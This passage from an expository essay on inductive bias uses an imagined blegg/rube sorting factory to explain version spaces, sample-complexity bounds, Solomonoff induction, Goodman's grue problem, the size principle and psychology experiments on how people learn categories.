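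Susan may have labelled every object correctly using the rule "at least three of the five features", which fits all seven examples but is not a list of requirements. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) point out in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* that a learner cannot learn a rule it has no way to describe. The worker can't be sure that this was the problem, because one mislabelled object can also leave the version space empty. If Susan put the translucent object in the wrong bin, "opaque things are bleggs" might have been right.

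More examples would not let the worker sort every object correctly. If all 32 kinds are equally common and Susan's rule requires at least three of the five features, even the best of the 244 rules the worker can consider missorts 10 kinds.

Utgoff and Mitchell's remedy is to let the program extend its own language. Here it would be enough to add four rules: "at least one of the five features", "at least two", "at least three" and "at least four". This brings the list to 248 rules, and all four new ones fit Susan's seven labels. An object with two defects would separate "at least four" from the other new rules.

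Gordon and DesJardins call a restriction *strong* if it leaves few rules and *correct* if the true rule is among them. The 248 rules are almost as strong a restriction as the 244, and they are correct if Susan counts features. But someone had to choose those four additional rules from more than four billion. A program that searches for additions has to try them in some order, and Gordon and DesJardins concede that a system that changes its bias as it learns is another bias.

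A preference is less rigid than a restriction, because enough examples can overrule it as long as every rule keeps some weight. This is why, according to the course notes, a preference bias is generally better than a restriction. But without a restriction, only the preference can favor one prediction over another for a new kind of object. A worker who admits all 2^32 rules and prefers none of them can do no better than toss a coin for each new kind.

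### How many examples a shorter list saves

A learner needs fewer examples when it chooses from a shorter list of rules, and a simple formula gives a number that is enough. *Computational Learning Theory*, a set of slides for Mitchell's textbook, credits the formula to David Haussler. The formula assumes that the labels are correct, that the true rule is on the list, and that the examples are independent random draws from the belt.

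Call a rule bad if it missorts at least a fraction ε of the objects on the belt. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, and *m* examples in a row with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is no more than e^(−ε*m*). If the list *H* has |*H*| rules, the chance that any bad one survives is therefore at most |*H*|e^(−ε*m*). To keep that chance down to δ, it is enough to have

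*m* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose the worker wants to be 95% sure of a rule that missorts fewer than 5% of objects, so that ε and δ are both 0.05. For the 244 rules, the formula gives 170 examples. Including the four extra rules raises this to 171. For all 2^32 rules, the formula gives 504, about three times as many as for the 244 rules, though the list is almost 18 million times as long.

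The formula does not show that a worker can generalise without bias. If all 32 kinds are equally common, a worker who has seen 504 objects has almost certainly seen every kind, so no new kinds are left to generalise to. Like Sterkenburg and Grünwald's error bound, the formula also covers only objects that arrive as they did in training, so it gives no guarantee about a kind that the belt never delivered.

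A rule can also meet the worker's 5% error limit while getting every object of a rare kind wrong. If one object in 10,000 is mixed, a rule that gets all the mixed ones wrong and the rest right has an error of only 0.01%. Setting ε to 0.0001 would exclude such a rule, but the formula then requires about 85,000 examples with the 244 rules and 252,000 with the full set.

Counting the rules on a list can't measure the strength of a bias when there are infinitely many, as there would be if the dividing line could fall at any shade between red and blue. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, instead uses the list's *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, which is the largest number of objects that its rules can divide in every possible way. A lower dimension means a stronger bias. For example, rules of the form "the size is between *a* and *b*" can divide two objects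 of different sizes in all four ways. With three objects, no such rule can include the smallest and the largest but leave out the middle one, so the dimension is 2.

Haussler also shows that a preference among rules can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. If the learner adopts the strictest surviving rule, as Find-S does, the bound on that number grows in proportion to the number of features. If it adopts the rule with the fewest requirements, the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, as long as the true rule is short. Finding the shortest rule is computationally hard in general, but Haussler describes a quick approximate method that needs only somewhat more examples. It repeatedly adds whichever requirement excludes the most remaining rubes.

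### Where the bias sits

Some of the bias comes from choosing which features to record, which happens before anyone picks a learning method. Gordon and DesJardins describe a learner that sees a small blue cube stay put on a table and a small red sphere roll off. If its bias favours size and colour, it may conclude that small blue objects are stable and wrongly predict that a small blue sphere will stay put. If it uses only shape, it will correctly predict that the sphere will roll off. In the factory, a worker who records only the five visible features cannot state the rule "things that glow are bleggs".

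A *decision tree* sorts an object by testing one feature at a time. ID3, a standard method for growing such trees, starts with the test that best separates the labels, adds more tests as needed, and never removes one. Riddle (1998) explains in her course notes that candidate elimination searches a limited set of rules exhaustively, while ID3 can represent every rule but searches only some of them. Mitchell (1997) notes in his lecture slides that this ability does "not really" make ID3 unbiased, because it prefers short trees with the most informative tests near the top.

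With one perfect blegg and one perfect rube as examples, any of the five questions separates the labels, so ID3 uses one and stops. The choice depends on how the program breaks ties. If it takes the first column in the data, and that column is colour, it learns "blue things are bleggs". With Susan's five one-defect bleggs added, it learns "blue or egg-shaped things are bleggs". This rule also disagrees with "at least three of the five" on 10 of the 32 kinds. But unlike the worker with 244 rules, ID3 can correct its tree when it is given more kinds.

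A *nearest-neighbour* method stores the examples and gives each new object the label of the most similar one, without forming an explicit rule. Its bias lies in how it measures similarity. If it counts the features that differ, the red object is one step from the perfect blegg and four from the perfect rube, so the method labels it a blegg. With just those two examples, it sorts by "at least three of the five". If a difference in colour instead counts for five steps and every other difference for one, the method labels the red object a rube from the same two examples.

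In a neural network the bias is spread over several places. One is the *architecture*, meaning how the units connect. *Petals Around the Rose*, a dice puzzle, gives a small illustration. One player rolls five dice and announces a number, and the others have to work out the rule. (A three scores 2, a five scores 4 and all other faces score nothing, because the "petals" are the dots around a central dot.) *What Rose Petals Teach Us about Induction* reports how many examples several methods needed before they got every new roll right:

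| Method | What it assumes | Examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression on the five numbers | the score changes in a straight line with each number | never succeeds |
| Fully connected network | the score is a smooth function of five numbers | more than 1,000 |
| Linear regression on how often each face appears | only these counts matter | 6 |
| Deep Sets, a network that ignores order | the order of the dice does not matter | 6 |

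This is one person's experiment on a toy problem, by someone who knew the rule when choosing the methods. But the best and worst results make sense. A straight line cannot produce the scores 0, 0, 2, 0, 4, 0. A method that looks only at the counts has six unknown scores to find, and each roll gives it one equation, so six suitable rolls are enough. Of the methods that succeeded, the fully connected network had the worst result, even after an automatic search through hundreds of settings. The Deep Sets network could never have succeeded if the order of the dice had mattered.

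Another part of a network's bias comes from the *optimiser*, the procedure that adjusts its connection strengths, or weights. The simplest possible network multiplies each of the five features by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "blegg". Training should bring the total to +1 for the perfect blegg and −1 for the perfect rube, and any five weights that add up to 1 will do that. The usual optimiser, *gradient descent*, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If all five weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally, and each ends at 0.2. The network has then learned the rule "at least three of the five", though a weight of 1 on colour and 0 on the other features would have fitted the two examples just as well.

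The units of measurement also matter. If somebody records colour as +3 and −3 while the other features stay at +1 and −1, gradient descent gives colour three times the weight of each other feature. The colour value is also three times as large, so colour counts nine times as much as any other feature. This is more than the other four combined, so the network sorts by colour alone.

*Earlier training* changes the starting point. Suppose colour is coded as +1 and −1 again, and the same network has already been trained in a factory where only colour mattered, so it starts with a weight of 1 on colour and 0 on everything else. It already gives both examples the right totals, so gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. It would put a red, furred egg with the rubes, whereas the network that started from zero would put it in the blegg bin.

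## Which rule should a learner prefer?

When two networks fit the same examples but sort a red, furred egg differently, the examples alone can't justify trusting one over the other. People usually prefer a rule because it is simple, makes the examples less of a coincidence, groups similar things together, or does the job the factory needs. Each standard helps with some objects, but each relies on something the examples do not contain.

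### Simplicity

The preference for simple explanations, *Occam's razor*, takes its name from the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. To apply it on the belt, the worker needs a way to measure simplicity. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed one that uses computer programs. Take a computer that can run any program, and write a random program for it by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2^−20, or about one in a million, and a particular 30-bit program is about 1,000 times less likely. The *Solomonoff prior* of some data *b* is the probability that a random program prints them. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, writes it as

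λ(*b*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ρ)),

where the sum runs over the programs ρ that print a string beginning with *b*, and ℓ(ρ) is the length of ρ in bits, counted only up to the point where it has printed *b*. Data are probable if a short program prints them or if many programs do.

A sorting rule whose shortest program has *L* bits therefore starts with a weight of about 2^(−*L*). "Blue things are bleggs" needs only a few instructions, however many features the objects have. A rule with no pattern needs a list of the bin for each kind of object, which takes 32 bits in the factory but more than a trillion bits if objects have forty features.

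This weighting comes with a guarantee. Suppose a worker keeps every rule that has fitted so far and puts each new object in the bin that has most of the remaining weight behind it. If Susan's rule has a 20-bit program, the worker will make at most 20 mistakes, even if there are a trillion kinds of object:

1. Before each object, the worker gives some probability to the bin that Susan is about to choose. The product of these probabilities is the probability the worker gave to her whole series of choices.
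2. Susan's own rule predicts every choice correctly and started with a weight of 2^−20, so the product can never fall below 2^−20.
3. The worker makes a mistake only when Susan's bin had a probability of one half or less. Each mistake therefore at least halves the product.
4. Twenty-one mistakes would bring the product down to 2^−21 or less, which is impossible.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a related bound. If the true rule starts with weight *w*, the probabilities that the worker ever gives to wrong bins add up to at most ln(1/*w*), which is about 14 for a 20-bit rule.

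The 20 mistakes can come at any time, so even with the guarantee, the worker may still get the red egg wrong. The guarantee also doesn't depend on simplicity, because the four steps don't require short programs to have the most weight. If the worker gave some absurd rule a weight of 2^−20 and Susan followed that rule, the worker would make at most 20 mistakes. Sterkenburg (2026) makes the same objection in general terms in *Solomonoff induction*. A learner with the Solomonoff prior can learn any computable pattern because the prior gives every one of them some weight, and it is not clear what a preference for the simpler ones adds.

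No worker could use the full prior, because no program can calculate it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed why. Suppose the worker's method is a program, and no two objects on the belt are alike. Susan could run the same program and always choose the bin to which it gives the lower probability. Her rule would be a program hardly longer than the worker's, yet the worker would be wrong every time. So a method that eventually learns every computable rule cannot itself be computable.

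### Blue until Friday

Program length also depends on the programming language. In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much the choice of language can matter. He called an emerald *grue* if somebody observes it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds that nobody observes before the date. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning by induction requires distinguishing "projectible" words, which people may extend to new cases, from words like "grue".

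An object is *bled* if it is blue and arrives before Friday, or if it is red and arrives on Friday or later. It is *relue* if it is red and arrives before Friday, or if it is blue and arrives on Friday or later. By Thursday evening, everything in the blegg bin is both blue and bled. On Friday, the rules "blue things are bleggs" and "bled things are bleggs" give opposite results for every object on the belt, even perfect bleggs. Susan's labels settle how to sort the kinds she has labelled, but if the date counts as a feature, there are 64 kinds instead of 32, and the worker has seen none of the 32 that can arrive from Friday on.

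Goodman argued that whether "bled" is more complicated than "blue" depends on which words one starts with. If one starts with "blue" and "red", the definition of "bled" mentions Friday. Let *c* be +1 for blue and −1 for red, and let *d* be +1 before Friday and −1 afterwards. Then *b* = *c* × *d* is +1 for bled objects and −1 for relue ones, and equally *c* = *b* × *d*. Someone who grew up with "bled" and "relue" would define a blue object as one that is bled before Friday or relue afterwards, so for them the definition of "blue" mentions Friday. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) compares this to a programming language that has no built-in multiplication but does have a built-in function for 17*x* − *y* − *x*² + 2*xy*.

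The same problem arises when rules are written as computer programs. Neth points out that on a suitably "gruesome" machine, the program for a row of zeros that later turns into ones is shorter than the program for a row of only zeros. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) describes a more general trick, in which a scientist packs all the assumptions of a theory into one new symbol, Ξ, and then states the theory as "Ξ = 0". Similarly, anyone can make the most absurd of the billion rules that fit the morning's examples as short as "blue" by inventing a one-syllable name for it.

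*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests avoiding such tricks by using a plain language such as assembly code, the basic instructions of a processor. An invented word would then have to come with its full definition. But this assumes that an ordinary processor is the right one, and an engineer could build one whose basic instructions include the invented word.

A better reply is that the choice of language matters less as examples accumulate. If 100 bits of code can translate one language into the other, choosing the wrong one raises the limit on the worker's mistakes by at most 100. Neth grants that all Solomonoff priors almost certainly converge on the same predictions eventually, but this gives the worker little help in sorting the next object on Friday morning. He also argues that this reply conflicts with the usual answer to the computability problem, which is to use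 a computable approximation. Each approximation rules out some computable pattern, and different approximations can rule out different patterns. Two workers who use different approximations may therefore never agree, however many objects they see.

Goodman's solution was that "green" is *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions, while nobody has used "grue". But every prediction about blue things that came true before Friday would also have come true of bled things. Scorzato proposes counting the length of a theory only in terms of quantities that people can measure directly. This favours "blue" over "bled", because a worker can identify a blue object by looking at it but also needs a calendar to identify a bled one. However, what a worker can measure directly seems to depend on the equipment. A detector that responds to blue until a technician changes its filter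 on Thursday night, and to red afterwards, would pick out bled objects without a calendar. Scorzato reports that no solution has won general acceptance in 70 years.

### Accessibility instead of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity is relative, because any preference among rules can be made to look like a preference for simplicity by giving the favoured rules the shortest codes. They propose *accessibility* instead. A rule is more accessible if it has a shorter description for a learner who can use everything already available to it. Their example is the text of *Hamlet*, which is long when written out in full. Someone with an internet connection can fetch it with a one-line command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only the title. Similarly, a worker who speaks English can describe "blue" in one word but needs a sentence to explain "bled".

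Their main theorem compares this kind of learner with any rival. It measures a predictor's loss on each label as −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to that label. A coin toss therefore costs one bit, and a correct prediction made with complete certainty costs nothing. Let *q* be the learner's background information, *x* the data and *p* the rival's program. Then

(learner's loss on *x*) − (rival's loss on *x*) ≤ *I*(*p* : *x*) + a constant,

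where *I*(*p* : *x*) is the number of bits of information about *x* that *p* contains and *q* does not.

Suppose five mixed objects arrive in the afternoon. The worker can only toss a coin for each and loses five bits, while a rival predicts all five labels with certainty and loses nothing. The theorem implies that the rival's program already contained five bits of information about those labels, up to the constant. Perhaps its programmer had seen Susan's notes or made a lucky guess. Ebtekar and his co-authors also prove that no short program can create such information from nothing, so superior reasoning alone cannot explain the rival's success. They claim only that no realistic alternative will do much better than their learner, which may still be wrong.

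They name four critics of the older view that Solomonoff's method is a gold standard for induction: Simon McGregor, Daniel Herrmann, Neth and Sterkenburg. Their proposal answers the complaint about language well, because it replaces the unanswerable question of which language is simplest with the answerable one of what the worker already knows. The drawback is that no preference is right for everybody. A worker who grew up with "bled" has different background information but the same guarantee, and the theorem gives no reason to favour either worker on Friday morning.

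Sterkenburg's other objections still stand. The new learner is no more computable than the old one, and Ebtekar and colleagues offer it as an ideal for unlimited computing power. Sterkenburg had argued a few months earlier that advice to approximate such an ideal is nearly empty. Every computable approximation loses the guarantee, and any computable method counts as an approximation under a suitable choice of machine. Anyone who recommends a particular approximation is recommending an inductive bias, and would do better to defend that bias directly.

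This last point seems right for the factory. The worker who weighted all the templates equally gave the red egg a 48% chance of being a blegg, and the worker who favoured short templates gave it 62%. If it is a blegg, their losses differ by less than 0.4 bits, so a bound with an unspecified constant is too coarse to distinguish between them.

### How the examples were chosen

A worker can sometimes learn from which examples turn up, as well as from their labels. Suppose Susan reaches into a collection of bleggs ten times and brings out a blue egg every time. This would be very unlikely if all eggs were bleggs and the collection held as many red ones as blue, but certain if only blue eggs were bleggs.

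The cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths based the *size principle* on this idea. Let |*h*| be the number of kinds of object that rule *h* puts in the category. If the examples are drawn independently from the category, and every kind in it is equally likely, a particular series of *n* examples that fit the rule has probability (1/|*h*|)^*n*. "Egg-shaped" covers 16 of the 32 kinds and "blue and egg-shaped" covers 8, so a series of ten blue eggs is (16/8)^10, or 1,024, times as probable under "blue and egg-shaped" as under "egg-shaped".

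Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, call this *strong sampling*. They contrast it with *weak sampling*, in which objects turn up regardless of their category, as they do on the belt. The chance of ten blue eggs in a row depends on what the belt carries and is the same whichever rule Susan uses to sort them, so the factor of 1,024 disappears.

Many situations fall in between. Navarro and colleagues imagine somebody whose first four beers are all Australian and about 4.5% alcohol. If that person treated them as four independent draws from all the world's beers, an 8.5% Belgian beer would seem almost impossible. In their model, each example has a probability θ of being a draw from the category and otherwise carries no information about it. The probability of an example that fits the rule is then θ/|*h*| + (1 − θ)/|*X*|, where |*X*| is the total number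 of kinds, here 32. If θ is one half, each blue egg favours the narrower rule by 5 to 3, and ten blue eggs favour it by about 165 to 1.

The size principle can pull against simplicity, because "egg-shaped" is the shorter rule. A worker who halves a rule's weight for each requirement starts out favouring it by 2 to 1. Whether ten blue eggs overturn that preference depends entirely on where they came from:

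| How the ten blue eggs reached the worker | Odds for "blue and egg-shaped" against "egg-shaped", from the examples alone | The same odds if each requirement halves a rule's weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten independent draws from the category | 1,024 to 1 | 512 to 1 |
| Each has a 50% chance of being such a draw | about 165 to 1 | about 83 to 1 |
| One draw, plus nine copies of the same egg | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
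| The belt delivered them regardless of category | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 |

Careless use of the principle gives absurd results. The rule "only perfect bleggs are bleggs" covers one kind of object and "blue things are bleggs" covers 16, so ten perfect bleggs favour the narrower rule by 16^10, or about a trillion, to 1. A worker who believed this would put every mixed object in the rube bin. But the figure assumes that Susan was equally likely to draw each of the 16 blue kinds. If half the objects on the belt are perfect bleggs and only one in 10,000 is mixed, almost any handful from the blegg bin will consist of perfect bleggs, whichever rule is true. Ten of them then favour the narrower rule by a factor of about 1.002 at most.

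The main weakness of this standard is that the worker has to know how somebody chose the examples, and can rarely tell this from the examples themselves. Navarro and colleagues mention the European naturalists of the 17th century, who had seen a great many swans, all white. They could not tell from these swans that Australian ones were different.

### Similarity and natural kinds

In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, Yudkowsky advises drawing simple boundaries around dense clusters of objects. He imagines each object as a point in a space with a dimension for every property. Ordinary bleggs form one dense cluster in this space and ordinary rubes another, with almost nothing in between. Dense clusters make useful categories because a few known properties of a member predict the others. The boundaries have to be simple because otherwise a learner could draw one around exactly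 the objects already seen, which would predict nothing about the next object.

By this standard the red egg is a blegg, as it was under the nearest-neighbour method that counts every feature equally. If egg shape, fur and vanadium also have a common cause, bleggs are what philosophers call a *natural kind*, a group that exists whether or not anyone has named it. The worker then has reason to expect those features to keep occurring together.

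The American philosopher W. V. Quine used natural kinds to answer Goodman. In 1969 he argued that people are born with a sense of which things are alike, and that natural selection has brought that sense roughly into line with the world. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) similarly suggests that people notice what green things have in common because recognising green things, but not grue ones, helped their ancestors. This explains why "blue" comes naturally to people, but it doesn't show that "blue" will keep working, because until Friday any animal that could recognise blue things was also recognising bled ones.

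The more serious objection is that similarity depends on how the objects are described, as well as on how much each feature counts. Suppose a worker records an object's colour and then, for each of the other four features, whether it is the one that usually goes with that colour. This description contains the same information as the original. A perfect blegg is blue with four matches and a perfect rube is red with four matches, so they now differ only in colour. The red egg is red with four mismatches, so it differs from the rube in four respects and from the blegg in all five. A worker who goes by similarity now puts it in the rube bin.

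The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a general result of this sort, the *ugly duckling theorem*. If every possible category counts as a property that two objects may share, every pair of different objects is equally similar. Of the 2^32 possible rules, 2^30 put both a perfect blegg and the red egg in the blegg bin, and just as many put both a perfect blegg and a perfect rube there.

Yudkowsky admits that his advice is a little circular, since nobody can tell how dense a cluster is without first doing some dividing. The clusters are still a fact about the belt, because two of the 32 kinds are common and the rest are rare in either description, and a worker can discover this without labels. But deciding which cluster a stray object belongs to requires a measure of distance, which the objects don't determine.

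### What the sorting is for

Some useful categories are not clusters. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader imagines collecting vanadium but being able to carry home only small rocks. He calls a small rock that contains vanadium a "sparg", although size and vanadium content are unrelated. The word saves him time, but in a different comment someone objects that a category based on what somebody wants has no bearing on what to expect. In another comment, someone replies that anybody who watches the collector come home will find that his rocks are spargs unusually often. The word therefore does help people make predictions, but more about the collector than about rocks.

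This suggests choosing the rule that serves the sorter's purpose. None of the other standards can identify that rule on its own. The metal factory and the night-light factory can show their workers the same objects with the same labels, so a rule's length, the number of kinds it covers and its fit with the clusters are the same in both. A learner that relies only on these standards will put the blue egg that contains palladium in the same bin at both factories, which will be wrong at one of them.

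In Bayesian terms, "sort by metal" and "sort by glow" fit all the labels equally well, so the examples don't change the odds between them. To be right in both places, a worker needs evidence about the people who run the factory, which a preference for short programs can't supply. If the worker starts with even odds, and a smelter in the yard is 100 times as likely at a metal factory as at a night-light factory, then seeing one makes the odds 100 to 1 in favor of metal. A prior can also include knowledge about people, such as the fact that most sorting plants extract metals. Ebtekar's accessibility can take such knowledge into account too, since the background information can include the company's website.

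Usefulness is not enough by itself either. A worker who knows that the factory wants vanadium knows which property to predict, but still has to guess whether the red egg contains any. To do that, the worker has to assume that the egg resembles those already opened in the ways that matter for metal. This is again a preference among rules, and choosing one requires the other standards.

### Two hard objects

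Suppose a worker who has watched Susan sort only perfect bleggs and perfect rubes now sees the purple egg. Of the 31 templates for "blegg" that fit her examples, 16 exclude the egg and 15 include it, the same split as for the red egg. But all 31 templates for "rube" exclude it, because each requires at least one rube feature and the purple egg has none. With only two bins, that is a good reason to choose the blegg bin. The egg is also more similar to the bleggs, however the five features are weighted, because purple is halfway between blue and red and the other four features are those of a blegg. Susan's examples came off the belt. If she had drawn them evenly from the whole category, the absence of purple ones would count against calling the egg a blegg. Her figures for the metal also make vanadium more likely, so the egg belongs in the blegg bin unless misplaced palladium does far more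 damage than misplaced vanadium.

A purple, egg-shaped, furred object that is also hard and translucent is evenly split between blegg and rube. Only 3 of the 31 templates for "blegg" accept it, and only 3 of the 31 for "rube". A worker who follows the majority of the "blegg" templates will therefore put it in the rube bin, and one who follows the majority of the "rube" templates will put it in the blegg bin. If all features count equally, the object is equally far from both clusters, and a little extra weight on shape or firmness puts it closer to one of them. Susan has no figure for its metal, but a worker who thinks vanadium and palladium equally likely can still choose the bin where a mistake does less harm. If palladium among the bleggs does 20 times as much damage as vanadium among the rubes, the worker should choose the rube bin.

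## How people sort when nobody states the rule

Psychologists have run versions of the factory experiment since the 1950s. Participants see unfamiliar objects, learn which category some of them belong to, and sort the rest without hearing the rule. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, by Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, begins its history of this work with Bruner, Goodnow and Austin, who treated a concept as a rule for telling objects apart in 1956. The rules in these early studies combined simple features, as in "large and red and round", and learning one was a kind of puzzle.

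The puzzles people find hard are evidence about their bias, because a learner with no preference among rules would find every rule for the same objects equally hard.

### Six ways to divide eight objects

Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins compared such rules in 1961. A set of university notes on the study, *Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins*, describes the materials. Each object was big or small, black or white, and a triangle or a square, which makes eight objects, and every rule put four of them in each category. There are 70 such rules, but only six types, because many differ only in which feature plays which part. With the factory's colour, shape and texture, the types look like this:

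| Type | An example: which objects are bleggs | Rules of this type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | blue things | 6 |
| II | blue eggs and red cubes | 6 |
| III | furred things if they are blue, smooth things if they are eggs | 24 |
| IV | anything with at least two of the three blegg features | 8 |
| V | blue things, except that the two smooth cubes swap bins | 24 |
| VI | anything with an odd number of blegg features | 2 |

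People learned Type I most easily and Type II next. Types III, IV and V were harder and about equal, and Type VI was the hardest. Later experimenters repeated the study and found the same order.

Type IV is a small version of "at least three of the five features", which may be Susan's own rule. People find it harder than Type II, even though Type II separates similar objects. Three objects differ from a furred blue egg in a single feature, and Type II puts two of them in the other bin. The advantage of Type II is that people can ignore texture.

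Rule length does not fully explain the order. Goodman and colleagues cite evidence that people find a rule harder to remember the more often it has to mention a feature. But the Type II and Type III rules in the table can both be written with four mentions. They differ in the number of features a person has to watch, which is two for Type II and three for Type III.

This preference also depends on the features being easy to separate. People tend to see the hue, brightness and saturation of a single patch of colour as a whole, and when experimenters used these as the features, Type II became harder than Types III, IV and V.

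### Sorting without any labels

In *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987) also removed the labels. They gave undergraduates at the University of Illinois drawings of ten cartoon animals and asked them to make two equal groups in whatever way seemed natural. The animals varied in head shape, number of legs, body markings and tail length. Two animals differed from each other in all four features, like a perfect blegg and a perfect rube. Each of the other eight differed from one of those two in a single feature.

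The researchers expected people to put each of the two opposites with its four near-copies. This sorting makes the groups as coherent as possible if all features count equally. Each animal then matches the others in its group on an average of 9.6 features and those in the other group on 6.4. Sorting by the number of legs alone gives averages of 9.2 and 7.2.

Every participant sorted by a single feature instead of the way the researchers expected. The two methods give different results for only two of the ten animals, but those two are like the red egg in that each has one feature that suggests the wrong group.

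Medin and colleagues then tried several ways to change this result. They used 14 animals with six features, since more complicated objects might encourage people to go by overall similarity. In another version, they drew every long tail differently and told people to use all the features. They also replaced the animals with descriptions of people's personalities. Almost nobody sorted by overall similarity in any of these experiments. In *A Two-stage Categorization Model of Family Resemblance Sorting*, Ahn and Medin (1989) built the habit into a model whose first step is to look for a defining feature.

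People stopped sorting by one feature when several features occurred together, especially if they could see how one might cause another. Sorting by overall similarity became fairly common when they knew something that made such connections obvious. So a worker who has heard that vanadium makes objects blue, furry and flexible may well sort differently from one who has only seen the objects. The students had nothing to gain or lose from how they sorted their animals, though, and using one feature took the least effort.

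### How fast a category narrows

In Joshua Tenenbaum's number game, some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 fit a hidden rule. The player sees a few of them and guesses which other numbers fit. After seeing only 16, people spread their guesses over even numbers, powers of two and numbers close to 16. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they mostly guess powers of two, though the rule "even numbers" also fits all four.

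The size principle explains this if the examples are random draws from the category. The range contains 50 even numbers but only six powers of two from 2 to 64. One example therefore favours powers of two by about 8 to 1, and four examples favour them by about 4,800 to 1.

Navarro and colleagues objected that earlier studies of this kind had reported only averages across people, and that some had told participants that the examples were a random sample. In their first experiment, 22 students in Adelaide answered questions such as whether a bacterium could survive at a given temperature. They first saw three temperatures at which it was known to survive, then five, then ten. Each time, they estimated the probability that it would survive at each of 24 other temperatures. If people treat examples as draws from the category, they should become less willing to generalize beyond the known range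 as they see more examples.

When new examples did not extend the range, people lowered the probability they gave to temperatures beyond its edge only slightly, by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The same measure fell by 3.0 points in a second experiment, in which 20 people played explorers sampling tropical food. Some were told that they had gathered the samples more or less at random, and others that the samples came from a helpful local guide, who would presumably offer only good ones. The guide's examples should have led people to narrow the category faster, but they made no detectable difference. Navarro and colleagues suspect that the hint was too subtle.

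The averages also hide large differences between people. The researchers estimated what share of the examples each person treated as real draws from the category. For the bacterium, the best estimate was 2% for one student and 47% for another. These two gave similar answers after three examples because they had also started with different expectations about how wide the range would be, but their answers drifted apart with more examples. Two other students both treated every example as a real draw but started with different expectations. Their answers began far apart and moved closer together. Two workers who see the same objects can therefore come to disagree even if they agreed after the first few.

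### Testing a hunch

In Peter Wason's 1960 game, the player chooses the examples. The experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and the player proposes other sets of three numbers and hears whether they fit. Many players suspect that the numbers must go up by two. They try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" each time, and confidently announce that as the rule, but the correct rule is "any three increasing numbers".

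No test of this kind could have exposed the mistake, because numbers that go up by two always increase. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed it immediately. Similarly, a worker who thinks bleggs are blue eggs and asks Susan only about blue eggs will never find out that red eggs count as bleggs too.

Psychologists have often treated this habit as a logical error. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, argue that it is usually close to the best strategy:

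1. The most useful question is one to which the answer would be "yes" under half of the remaining rules, since either answer then eliminates half of them.
2. If most rules cover only a small share of the possible objects, the answer for a random object will usually be "no", and this eliminates few rules.
3. People can keep only a few rules in mind, so they cannot search the whole list for a question that divides it evenly.
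4. They can still choose an object that fits a rule they have in mind. This raises the number of rules under which the answer is "yes" and brings the split closer to half.

The factory's templates show how this works. After Susan labels one perfect blegg, 32 templates remain. Suppose the worker can think of only one of them, "blue and egg-shaped". A blue egg fits 42% of the 32 on average, while any other object fits only 18%. Asking about a blue egg therefore yields about 0.75 bits of information on average, compared with 0.60 for other objects. (A worker who could survey all 32 would do better still by asking about an object with one defect, which divides them exactly in half.)

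The argument depends on categories being small, and Navarro and Perfors offer a reason to expect that they are. People prefer categories whose members resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. A few objects can be unusually alike by chance, but the average resemblance within a large group is usually close to the average across all objects. The best categories therefore tend to be small, like the category of dogs, which excludes most animals.

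This is a good general defence of the habit, but it fits the factory less well. "Blue things" and "at least three of the five features" each cover half of the 32 kinds of object, so step 2 does not apply to them. Wason's rule is also an unlucky case for the player, because it covers everything that fits the narrower rules people think of first.

Players of Zendo, a tabletop game about finding hidden rules, build their own test objects. In *Grounding Compositional Hypothesis Generation in Specific Instances*, Bramley, Rothe and colleagues ran a computer version with 30 people and ten rules about arrangements of coloured cones. For each rule, players saw one arrangement that followed it and built seven more to test. They then had to say which of eight new arrangements followed the rule; four of them did.

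Participants were right 66% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They did worst on "all are blue or small". On that rule, "nothing is upright" and "there is exactly one blue", they were not reliably better than chance. They correctly rejected 76% of the arrangements that broke the rule but recognised only 57% of those that followed it, which suggests that the rules they guessed were often too narrow.

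Bramley and colleagues think that people start with an arrangement that follows the rule, describe something in it, and turn the description into a guess. This would explain why "there's a red" is easier to find than "nothing is upright". Their model of this process predicted people's answers better overall than a model that generates random logical rules and checks them. About 20% of the rules generated by the second model were true of every arrangement, and another 15% could not be true of any. But the evidence for the first model is thin, because it fit only ten of the 30 players best. The random-rule model fit three best, and random guessing fit the other 17 best.

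### Shape, pattern and size

Children who learn a new word for an object have to guess what else it applies to. In the usual experiment, an adult names an unfamiliar object and the child chooses which others have the same name. Children and adults tend to go by shape more than by texture, size or colour.

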